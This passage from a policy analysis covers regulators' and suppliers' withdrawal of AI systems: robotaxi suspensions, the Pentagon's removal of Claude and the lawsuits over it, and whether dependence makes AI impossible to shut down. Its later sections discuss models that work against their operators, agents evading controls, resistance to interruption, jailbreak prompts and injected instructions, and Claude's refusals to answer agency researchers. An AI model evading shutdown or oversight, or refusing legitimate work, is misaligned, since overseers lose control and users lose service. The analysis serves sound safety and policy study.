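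The defect alone would probably have justified only a narrow measure. Cruise had reported more than 5 million driverless miles, so one such crash is a rate of about 0.2 per million miles, and a software change could address the defect. But the case for keeping the cars on the road depended on b, and the evidence for b came largely from Cruise. If a regulator can't trust a company's crash reports, it can't safely rely on that company's estimates to justify a smaller withdrawal.

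The state also had fewer options then. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the company agreed to halve its fleet at the department's request. But the department's formal powers allowed only a complete halt, according to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains changes to the rules for test permits. On 28 April 2026, the state adopted rules allowing targeted restrictions, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It used them on Waymo less than seven months later.

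The department set no end date for the suspension, but gave Cruise a list of steps to complete before it could apply to get its permits back. Cruise could still test in California with a driver in the car. Two days after the suspension, it stopped driverless service in the rest of the country too. In 2024 it resumed driving in several cities with people behind the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

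California had ordered a temporary suspension, but the service never came back. The suspension wasn't the only cause, since the robotaxi company was already costing General Motors a great deal. But a company without revenue may run out of money or give up before its engineers finish. Anyone considering a full suspension should therefore allow for a much larger T than the engineers estimate, and for the possibility that the service ends for good.

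### China's permit freeze

After the Wuhan outage, Chinese regulators temporarily stopped issuing new robotaxi permits nationwide. A freeze takes no cars off the road, so S is zero and passengers keep their existing service. It limits the damage if other companies' cars have the same weakness, because their fleets can't expand into new places during the investigation. But it doesn't reduce the risk from cars already in use. In the rule, a freeze stops m from growing and leaves d unchanged.

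Regulators had good evidence that something was seriously wrong, since a hundred or more cars had stopped in traffic in one evening, but much less evidence about why. If Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop, as the preliminary inquiry reportedly found, the obvious remedy was to control who could send that order. A nationwide freeze makes more sense if the cars had lost their connection, because other companies then needed to check what their own cars would do if the same thing happened.

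No official finding has appeared, so outsiders can't tell what Baidu had to prove before it restarted in Wuhan four months later. Meeting the draft national standard's requirement about lost connections would have been one sensible condition. Restarting mainly in outlying districts also made sense, because fewer cars would be in dangerous places if the fault recurred.

### Legal powers

| Law | Who can act | Available measures | Is there a duty to weigh the harm of withdrawal? |
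|---|---|---|---|
| California's permit rules | The state DMV | Limits on roads, weather, hours or fleet size, a human on board, suspension, revocation | No |
| US federal recall law | The manufacturer, or NHTSA by order | A remedy for the defect | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Secretary of State | Changing, suspending or withdrawing an authorisation | Not in each case, but the system must aim to improve road safety overall |
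| EU AI Act | The provider or a national authority | Correcting, disabling, withdrawing or recalling a system | No specific duty, but authorities must act proportionately |

California's rules set out the choice in the most detail. The department normally has to give 30 days' notice before it restricts or suspends a permit, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime.

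This procedure has no clear place for considering the harm that withdrawal might cause. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard only by the danger of letting operations continue. The hearing is limited to the legal grounds for suspension, which do not include injuries the suspension might cause. A company could try to raise those injuries under the ground of "unreasonable risk", arguing that a risk is not unreasonable if the alternative is worse. Inside Global Tech notes that the rules do not define the term.

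Another provision lets the department immediately suspend cars under an open federal recall of their automated driving system. Waymo's freeway recall of 19 November covers its whole driverless fleet and had no finished remedy. As written, the rules therefore allowed California to suspend every Waymo car in the state over a defect that affected only freeway driving. It didn't, but the provision gives companies a reason to delay filing recalls, when a safety regulator should want them filed promptly.

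A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, has to approve how robotaxi companies protect their passengers. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. A company that satisfies one agency may still need the other's approval before it expands.

Federal recall law regulates the vehicle, not permission to run a service. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and fix the defect for free. NHTSA can also order a recall after investigating. A recall doesn't by itself forbid anyone to drive the car, and the manufacturer doesn't need NHTSA's approval to resume service. Waymo owns all its cars, so it can keep them off freeways while it prepares a remedy. A company that had sold its cars to the public would have to reach thousands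 of owners, some of whom would be driving at the time.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State authorise a vehicle to drive itself, then change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act comes closest to requiring the comparison in the decision rule. Its safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for road safety to be better than it would be without those vehicles. The second aim includes the harm of absence, because people who can't use an automated car will usually travel some other way. But this aim guides the system as a whole, and the Act doesn't require an estimate before each suspension. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

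Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it "to a halt in a safe state". This covers harm caused by the stop itself, but not harm caused by no longer having the system. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, "as appropriate", which leaves room for a narrow measure if a wide one would hurt more people.

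Neither article applies directly to cars, because the EU regulates cars under separate vehicle approval law. When the European Commission writes detailed rules for AI in vehicles under that law, it must take into account the AI Act's technical requirements, which include Article 14's stop function but not Article 20's duty to take corrective action. The Act's high-risk duties will apply more directly to systems that help control electricity supplies or sort emergency calls. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into certain regulated products to 2 August 2028.

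None of these laws requires an authority to publish an estimate of the harm a withdrawal will cause. They could reasonably require one within a few weeks of an emergency order, if the order is still in force. Requiring one before the order would be a mistake, because the delay could be deadly and the early numbers would be poor. California's hearing would be a natural place to examine the estimate, if the rules let companies and passengers raise the subject.

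### What a company should show before service returns

California will keep Waymo off its freeways until the company shows that its corrective action works. The state wants evidence that the driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The state has given no timeline for its review, Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo was still working on a remedy on 30 November, Rivers reports.

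The state has not published a numerical target that Waymo must meet, and an obvious target would be impractical. If the state wanted strong evidence that closed-lane incidents had fallen to a tenth of their estimated rate, roughly five per million freeway miles, Waymo would have to drive about 6 million freeway miles without such an incident. That would take more than a year if test cars with drivers on board covered 100,000 freeway miles a week.

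Counting closures instead of miles would be much quicker. If the cars met 300 closures and entered none, the state could be fairly confident that they would enter fewer than one in 100 similar closures. Engineers could stage many of the closures on a test track. The test should include missing signs, closures marked only by cones, lanes that crews close at short notice, and police slowing traffic with a moving roadblock. Otherwise, Waymo might fix the causes of past incidents and miss the next variation.

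One in 100 may still be too many, since a fleet could meet hundreds of closures a week. The cars should return in stages, perhaps with drivers on board first, then without drivers in daylight, and only then at night. Waymo and the state should agree in advance on what would trigger another withdrawal, such as one car entering a lane where people are working. The decision would then not depend on a committee's view of whether the latest incident was unusual.

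California normally requires a company to drive at least 25,000 test miles before approving it for a new type of road. To regain approval that the state has withdrawn, the company has to submit data describing how it fixed the problem, with no minimum mileage. That flexibility is useful because the company can run tests suited to the defect. But a company returning to freeways after two failed fixes should have to provide at least as much evidence as one seeking approval for the first time.

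## What to do when the model belongs to an outside supplier

Waymo builds the model that drives its cars. When the cars kept entering closed freeway lanes, the company knew which vehicles had the fault and could keep all of them off freeways. An organisation that rents its model from a supplier has much less control. It can stop using the model but can't repair it, and it may lose the model because of something another customer did.

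Thousands of products can be built on one general-purpose model, and its supplier may not know that lives depend on some of them. Suppose a hospital buys a program that sorts patients by urgency from a software firm, which rents the underlying model through a cloud company. The supplier that trained the model may see only the cloud company's account. If it slows the model down because criminals elsewhere are using it to write malware, the emergency department slows down too. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can identify paying customers fairly easily, but finding the people who use those customers' products may take identity checks and agreements to share data.

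### Who can stop the model

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | If the outside connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| On the supplier's servers | The supplier or its cloud company, for everyone at once | The customer loses the model immediately |
| On servers the customer controls | The customer | The model keeps working inside the customer's network |
| In the vehicle or robot | The operator, if the order reaches each unit | The model keeps working |

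The Pentagon used the middle arrangement for Claude, a general-purpose model made by the AI company Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and then could not access, alter or shut down the copy in use. It couldn't see what military users typed and could enforce its ban on certain uses only through the contract. To change the model, it had to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving.

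A customer with its own copy of the model is safe from a sudden cut-off. But a supplier that discovers the model is dangerous can only warn the customer and offer a replacement. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful about partners who hold copies.

Driving companies seem to have little exposure so far to a supplier remotely cutting off its model. Waymo uses Google's Gemini in training. If Google withdrew it, Waymo's cars could keep driving on their own copies of the driving software, but Waymo would need another way to train later versions. A dispute is unlikely because Alphabet owns both companies. Carmakers have also connected their cars to outside models for conversation. Volkswagen, for example, added ChatGPT to its voice assistant in 2024, and drivers can still drive without it.

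Robotics firms vary more. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, worked with OpenAI on its robots' models until February 2025, then ended the partnership to build its own. Google DeepMind supplies models for other companies' robots, and in June 2025 it introduced one that runs on the robot without a network connection. Companies rarely disclose publicly how much of a robot's work depends on a remote server, but a buyer can test this by disconnecting the robot from the network while it is carrying an object.

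### What a supplier can restrict

O'Brien and colleagues sort a developer's options into five groups and suggest combining them to suit the danger. They were thinking mainly of catastrophic misuse, so the last column describes how each option would affect a safety-critical customer who had done nothing wrong.

| Measure | Examples | Effect on a safety-critical customer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Ban an account, or admit only approved ones | A mistaken ban removes the model completely |
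| Limit frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, or the number of applications | The service may fail at its busiest |
| Limit capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can consider, stop it setting its own sub-goals | The model still answers, but refuses or mishandles some requests |
| Limit uses | Bar high-stakes applications, or block access to other software | Customers who described their use honestly lose the model first |
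| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut its power, or destroy it | Everyone needs a fallback at once |

Of these restrictions, a limit on frequency can be the worst for an emergency service. Suppose an ambulance control room sends 600 prompts in a normal hour and the supplier caps it at 1,000. Nobody notices the cap until a storm raises the number to 1,800 and the supplier rejects 800 of them, or 44%. The staff then have to handle those calls without the model when they are busiest.

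Limits on capabilities are also hard to notice, because the model keeps running. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and the court found no evidence that the CDC suspected malice. Restrictions designed for the public can easily block legitimate questions about dangerous diseases from public health staff. Before tightening its filters in an emergency, a supplier should test them on sample prompts from its critical customers.

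Some restrictions may have to take effect automatically, because a person would act too late. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks instructions for making a new pathogen. But automatic bans are risky when a service handles text from strangers. An attacker could send an emergency service a message containing hidden instructions to the model, and a program that detects such attacks might then ban the service for passing the message on. For critical accounts, blocking the suspicious message and calling the customer would be safer.

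A high-stakes use is easiest to prohibit before anyone depends on it. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons may be wiser than planning a fallback.

### Customers who can't simply lose access

Under one proposed plan for critical customers, the supplier and the customer agree long before an emergency on what will replace the model, and the supplier puts the customer on an approved list. If the supplier later has to restrict the model, approved customers may keep full access while everyone else loses it. If approved customers lose full access too, they switch to an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

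In the first of their two invented scenarios, described earlier, a limit on use exempts approved customers. A company raises the number of prompts its customers can send per hour, which makes it practical to run agents, programs that use the model to carry out long tasks by themselves. Journalists then discover that some agents are helping to destabilise a small country's government, and others turn out to be stealing secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for customers who aren't approved, and lifts it after spending several months identifying the culprits and adding safeguards.

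The company also contacts any safety-critical customers among them to discuss their fallbacks. This is the weakest step in the scenario, because the company would have to recognise customers who may never have told it what they do, and the discussion would take place after the restriction had started. A supplier could reduce the problem by asking every business customer each year what would happen to people if the service stopped for a day.

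In the second, harder scenario, someone leaks a rival company's powerful model, and people use it to write prompts that get past the safeguards on Model C. Model C's developer can't close the gaps quickly enough, and the model starts giving out dangerous information, including a method for making airborne rabies. The developer decides against keeping approved customers connected because attackers could use the leaked model to break into their accounts and continue from there. Everyone loses access, and safety-critical customers get priority in switching to simpler systems or human operators. Service returns only after the developer has retrained its defences and tested the model.

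An approved list therefore protects a customer when other users are the problem. It protects much less when the model itself is defective or attackers can take over approved accounts, so every customer on the list still needs a fallback.

A supplier could make a hijacked account less useful by limiting what each approved account can do. If an ambulance service's account accepts only a description of symptoms and returns one of 20 priority codes, a thief can't use it to get a recipe for a pathogen. The supplier might safely keep such an account open when it would have to close a general one. Such limits would work poorly for a research hospital whose staff need to be able to ask the model about anything.

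Switching to a rival model can be hard because the failed supplier's other customers may try to switch at the same time. Suppose three suppliers each handle 100 units of work and have room for 20 more. If one shuts down, the other two can take on only 40 of its 100 units, leaving 60 unserved. A hospital that tested the rival model under normal demand would not have discovered this shortage. It needs either capacity reserved with the rival or a fallback that doesn't depend on a large remote model.

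### Removing Claude from the US government

In 2026, the US government tried to remove a general-purpose model from all its agencies, including the military, which was about to go to war. The case tests much of the plan, although O'Brien and colleagues mostly imagined a supplier withdrawing a model from its customers, and here a customer was dropping a supplier's model.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By February 2026 it was the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. The technology company Palantir operated one platform that used Claude, the Maven Smart System, which organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Analysts fed this material to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according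 to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which republishes a BBC report. People could plausibly have died if Claude had given a bad answer or failed to answer.

The Pentagon wanted its contract with Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

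When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said Anthropic would keep providing its service for up to six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which was sensible advice but came three days after the president's order. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. Most office uses are safe to stop quickly, but an order covering every agency was bound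 to affect some uses that nobody had checked.

The Pentagon's technical instructions followed in early March. Commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from systems including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had the same deadline for their Pentagon work. One official could grant exemptions, but only for mission-critical work that had no viable alternative and came with a plan for managing the risk. This resembles an approved list, but units had to apply for a place on it after the withdrawal had begun.

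Contractors had trouble working out what the order covered. Trade associations told the court that their members had included work produced with Claude in products they sold to the government, and had no clear guidance on what to do about it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions. Tracing a model through several layers of products is therefore difficult, even for a government that can order its contractors to look for it.

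The Pentagon missed Hegseth's six-month deadline for removing Anthropic's products. On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the order and 39 days after the deadline, the Pentagon said it had stopped using the products.

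Michael said Maven's work had moved "months ago", but people familiar with the system told the BBC that Claude was still part of it, and still in use in operations against Iran, the week before the October announcement. Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

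Falling back on an older model, one of the options O'Brien and colleagues list, would not have helped the Pentagon, because the objection was to the supplier and covered every version of Claude. The Pentagon needed other companies' models, and in February none was running in its classified systems. It signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael later said that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without a dispute, since any supplier might fall behind its rivals. He also said that military users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. If so, Claude's absence may have been doing little harm by September. But speed and popularity are weak evidence of how often a model misses targets or misidentifies civilians, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a comparison of errors.

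The six-month phase-out looks odd for a supplier the government considered a threat. Anthropic pointed this out in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A delay makes sense under the earlier rule for choosing a withdrawal if an abrupt stop would do more harm than several more months of use. The Pentagon could reasonably have believed that during a war, but that belief is harder to reconcile with the view that the supplier might sabotage the model at any moment.

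Judge Rita Lin of the California court drew a similar conclusion from the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. That argument is weaker than it looks, because an organisation can both depend on a model and fear it. Lin had stronger evidence in an email Michael sent to Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

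This removal was also fairly easy in some respects, because Anthropic had offered to help with the handover, the copies already in use kept working, and commanders had months to prepare. A customer would have none of these advantages if a supplier suddenly shut down a model running on the supplier's own servers.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government had not given the company a fair chance to respond. Neither decision required the Pentagon to keep using Claude, so the removal could continue.

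The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the CDC incident, and on the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges didn't think Anthropic meant any harm. They said that under this law a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge thought the law required hostile intent.

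The two courts considered different dangers. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't access a military system to switch Claude off. The appeals court was more concerned that Anthropic might build unwanted restrictions into a model before delivering it. Testing each new version before use, as the Pentagon already does, should catch many such restrictions. It is less likely to catch one that takes effect only in an unusual situation, which is also when a refusal would be most dangerous.

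As of early December 2026, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

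### Outages, retirement and bankruptcy

A customer can also lose access to a model without any dispute. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services were largely unavailable for more than four hours. Engineers had installed new monitoring software, which overloaded the system that manages the company's servers and locked the engineers out of the tools they needed to remove it. A supplier that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can still be down for nearly nine hours a year. A second supplier may not help, because it may well rent servers from the same cloud company.

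Retirement is easier to plan for because suppliers announce it. In July 2023, OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would retire many of its older GPT-3 models. Customers who had trained their own specialised versions had to repeat that training on a newer model. Six months is plenty for an office chatbot, but a hospital that needs nine months to test and approve a replacement would have to rely on its fallback for three months or use a model it hasn't finished testing. Retirement can also remove the older model a customer was counting on as its fallback.

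A supplier that runs out of money may give very little notice. Embodied, an American company, sold a robot companion for children called Moxie, which needed remote servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024, the company announced that it was closing after a funding round collapsed, and warned owners that their robots would stop working. It later released software that let owners run a substitute server. Losing Moxie upset children but endangered nobody. If the supplier of a care robot that lifts patients disappeared, the robot would still need to be able to put a patient down safely and be operated by hand.

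### Terms to agree in advance

O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require fallback plans and to let the supplier restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. A contract for a safety-critical service should be much more specific. The customer should declare what it uses the model for and report any change, and resellers should have to pass this information to the supplier. Each side should name someone the other can reach at any hour.

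The supplier should give at least as much notice of retirement as the customer needs to test a replacement. If the two sides have a dispute, the supplier should continue the service for a fixed handover period, unless the model is too dangerous to keep running. Anthropic and the Pentagon both accepted the need for a handover, but they would have done better to agree on its length before their dispute.

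Some customers may want the right to a copy of the model if the supplier goes bankrupt. Suppliers will be reluctant to give away their most valuable asset, and many hospitals couldn't run a large model anyway. A more realistic contract term would have a cloud company keep the model running for several months, with the customer paying for the servers. If the fallback depends on a second supplier, the contract should also reserve capacity with that supplier.

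A large penalty for interrupting the service could discourage a supplier from withdrawing a model that is hurting people. It would be better to excuse a supplier that withdraws the model in good faith, and to penalise one that fails to warn its customers or refuses to take part in drills. In these drills, held once or twice a year at an agreed quiet time, the supplier blocks the customer's account for an hour and both sides see what happens.

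### The power to order a withdrawal

A contract doesn't help if the supplier won't withdraw a dangerous model. In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making the request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, who can offer other ways to reduce the risk.

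The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes state laws in California and New York that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports would help an authority discover that a model is dangerous, but they wouldn't identify the services that depend on it.

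Article 93 doesn't specifically require the Commission to find that out either. The structured dialogue would be a good time to ask the provider which safety-critical customers it knows about, what each would fall back on and how long each would need to switch. The Commission could then set a later date for those customers than for everyone else, or the same date if their accounts were part of the danger.

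## Does dependence make an AI impossible to shut down?

When a supplier withdraws one model, it is sensible to give safety-critical customers extra time to replace it. But if every hospital, power company and emergency service always needs more time, the shutdown never happens. Some writers on AI risk think people could lose control of a dangerous AI in this way, even though its off switch still works.

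### The argument from dependence

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) cite dependence in answering the question of why people couldn't just turn off a dangerous AI. They compare AI to the internet, which is now essential and has no simple off switch. AIs might come to run energy grids, or hold practical knowledge that nobody has written down. People would hand over more and more tasks until they lacked the skill to take them back. Shutting the AIs down would then be "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible".

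The argument is strongest when it assumes neither a hostile AI nor a broken switch:

1. Essential services come to rely on an AI because it works better or more cheaply than what it replaced.
2. Stopping it would then cause immediate and visible harm.
3. The danger of leaving it running is uncertain or further off.
4. The people in charge therefore put off stopping it, and the services rely on it even more while they wait.
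5. So a dangerous AI can keep running although somebody has the power to switch it off.

O'Brien and colleagues write in a footnote that as dependence grows, customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators may discourage a developer from restricting its model. The developer also risks losing business to less cautious rivals. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that an AI that always obeys an order to stop is safe only if people judge well when to give the order and then give it, which they may be tempted not to do while they are enjoying the AI's benefits.

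### How well the premises hold

Services are coming to rely on AI, but they can often still manage without it. Waymo's passengers can call a human driver, and there is only limited evidence that AI causes lasting loss of skill in medicine. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which, once AI passes a critical level of ability, society tips into a dependence that policy alone can't reverse. The paper reports that current evidence supports the model's rates of skill decay, but not the tipping point.

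Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that people may not want an AI that anyone can easily deactivate, because that would make the service less reliable. This is a good point, and the Wuhan stoppage supports it if Baidu's engineers did stop the cars by command.

The premise that withdrawing a model does visible harm fits some services much better than others. If an emergency call centre loses its model on a busy night, callers wait and the cause is obvious. But when robotaxis are taken off the road, the harm is hard to see, while a driverless car in a closed freeway lane makes the news. California barred Waymo from its freeways over near misses, so officials may be too quick to withdraw a robotaxi's model rather than too slow.

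Evidence on whether people hesitate is mixed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages until 1 July. This shows that a developer can withdraw a major model quickly, but one of the two had been public for only three days, so few services could have come to depend on it. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude slowed Claude's removal but didn't prevent it.

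Perez also used two language models to classify reports of harm from AI, and found that the system wasn't stopped in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, the missing element was legal authority or technical capacity, and for physical harms it was mostly technical capacity. The figures don't show how often dependence made people reluctant, but they suggest that better means of stopping AI systems would prevent more injuries than greater willingness to stop them.

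People can also fail to stop a machine that nobody needs. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez writes that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Stopping the escalator would have caused almost no disruption. It's hard to know what each rider was thinking, but an organisation can at least make a named person responsible for pressing the button.

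### Unable or unwilling

The word "impossible" covers several different obstacles, and they need different remedies.

| What prevents the stop | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach every copy | Someone has leaked the model | Guarding the copies beforehand |
| Other systems carry on the work | Software has already acted on the model's output | A list of those systems and a plan to stop them together |
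| Nothing else can do the job | An emergency centre has too few call-takers | A fallback |
| People won't accept the cost | A company would lose customers | Legal authority and triggers agreed in advance |

Dependence can make an AI model hard to shut down but not impossible, whereas a leaked model may be beyond anyone's power to stop. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could prevent governments from restraining AI development, and treats society's dependence on AI as a political obstacle rather than a technical one. Barnett rates dependence "difficult" to reverse and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible". Barnett also notes that a government could halt the development of more powerful systems and let people keep using the existing ones. That would avoid much of the disruption of stopping, provided the existing systems are safe enough to keep.

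Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Suppose a model that sorts emergency calls starts giving out wrong addresses. Switching it off prevents new mistakes, but the ambulances it has already misdirected keep driving, and a second program may keep moving other ambulances to cover for them. Someone has to know about both groups of ambulances and call their crews. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an off switch works well in many settings. It works if people notice the danger in time, can trace it to parts they can reach, and can interrupt those parts without creating a greater hazard. Their analysis is conceptual, so they don't estimate how often these conditions fail.

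They also observe that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system while finding them harder and harder to use, as dependence makes stopping more harmful. Suppose an emergency call centre sorts calls with a model whose fault kills five people a year. When the centre installed the model, working without it would have led to three deaths a year, so stopping it would have saved two lives a year. Experienced staff have since left, and working without it would now lead to eight deaths a year. If the centre stops the model today and takes two years to retrain its staff, six more people die in that time than if it had kept the model running. After that, the stop saves two lives a year, so it takes another three years to make up for the six deaths.

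The best choice is to retrain the staff first and stop this model in two years, so a manager who leaves it running for now is not being weak. Leaving it running without retraining anyone would be a mistake, because next year's calculation would give the same answer or a worse one.

A much greater danger would justify an immediate stop. A 1% chance each year of a disaster that kills 10,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, far more than the eight. The people in charge might still delay, because the eight deaths would follow directly from their order, while the disaster probably won't happen this year. The dependence argument is most convincing here, but it describes a mistake that people are likely to make and could still avoid.

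### Reactors, lifts and trains

People already depend on dangerous machines that engineers design to stop. O'Brien and colleagues say emergency shutdown is common in nuclear plants, financial markets and lifts. Stopping these systems is not always simple. Perez notes that anyone can stop an escalator with a button, but operators must shut down a process plant in sequence, and the trains on a railway form a network. In 1893 the US Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes, which let the locomotive engineer control the whole train's speed.

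Shutting down a nuclear reactor, like shutting down a driverless car, doesn't end the danger. The reactor's fuel keeps producing heat, so the cooling has to keep working. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as intended after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling and three of them melted down.

Japan's nuclear shutdown after the 2011 Fukushima accident is a useful test of the dependence argument. Japan had been getting more than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, yet it ran no reactors from September 2013 to August 2015. It paid heavily for imported fuel, but it managed without them. It also had time to prepare, because many reactors closed one by one as their scheduled inspections came due. But an emergency withdrawal of an AI model might remove every copy within a day.

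The comparison also works only if the machine has a safe state. A car can park, and a lift can wait at a floor with its doors open. An emergency call service has no equivalent, because stopping it would leave calls unanswered. Perez complains that laws requiring a halt in a safe state, such as the EU AI Act, rarely specify what counts as one. For a service that must run continuously, the only sensible way to stop the model is to hand its work to another service that is already able to take it.

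Some continuous services can at least scale back. A call centre that loses its model could handle only life-threatening cases for a few hours and ask other callers to ring back. It would then need fewer staff on the first night, but it couldn't keep this up for a month.

### A faulty model and a model working against its operators

So far we have assumed that the model is merely defective. A driving model that misreads traffic cones does so whether or not anyone plans to withdraw it, and it doesn't interfere with the withdrawal. Engineers can therefore often still let it finish a trip and park.

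A model might instead work against its operators, because training gave it aims they didn't intend or because an intruder has tampered with it. AI agents have already evaded controls that people placed on them, but nothing in the Waymo, Cruise or Baidu incidents suggests that a driving model did so. The worry applies more to general-purpose models that can plan and use other software, including any that help run a fleet or a power grid.

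| Decision | Faulty model | Model suspected of working against its operators |
|---|---|---|
| How to stop it | It can help, if the fault doesn't affect stopping | Separate equipment stops it |
| What to believe | Its logs and reports, after a check | Records that it can't alter |
| What takes over | An older version, if that lacks the fault | A system that it didn't build, test or configure |
| When to switch | After arranging an orderly handover | As soon as the fallback can cope |

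Stopping the suspect model and running the fallback must not depend on that model's cooperation or advice. For example, if the model schedules staff, it shouldn't decide who is on duty on the night it is withdrawn. If it writes software, someone else should check the fallback's code. An older version of the model may have learned the same unwanted aims, so it isn't a safe replacement until people have tested it.

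Treating every defect as sabotage would hurt people, because a simple onboard controller may have to stop a car in its lane where the full model could have reached a car park. The operator needs some evidence of sabotage, such as a command that nobody issued or an altered record, before it chooses the rougher stop. With a better fallback, the operator can be cautious with less risk of hurting people.

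### What safe interruptibility solves

Computer scientists have studied one reason a model might come to resist being stopped. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to prefer those that bring more reward. If people keep interrupting it, the lost reward can change what it learns.

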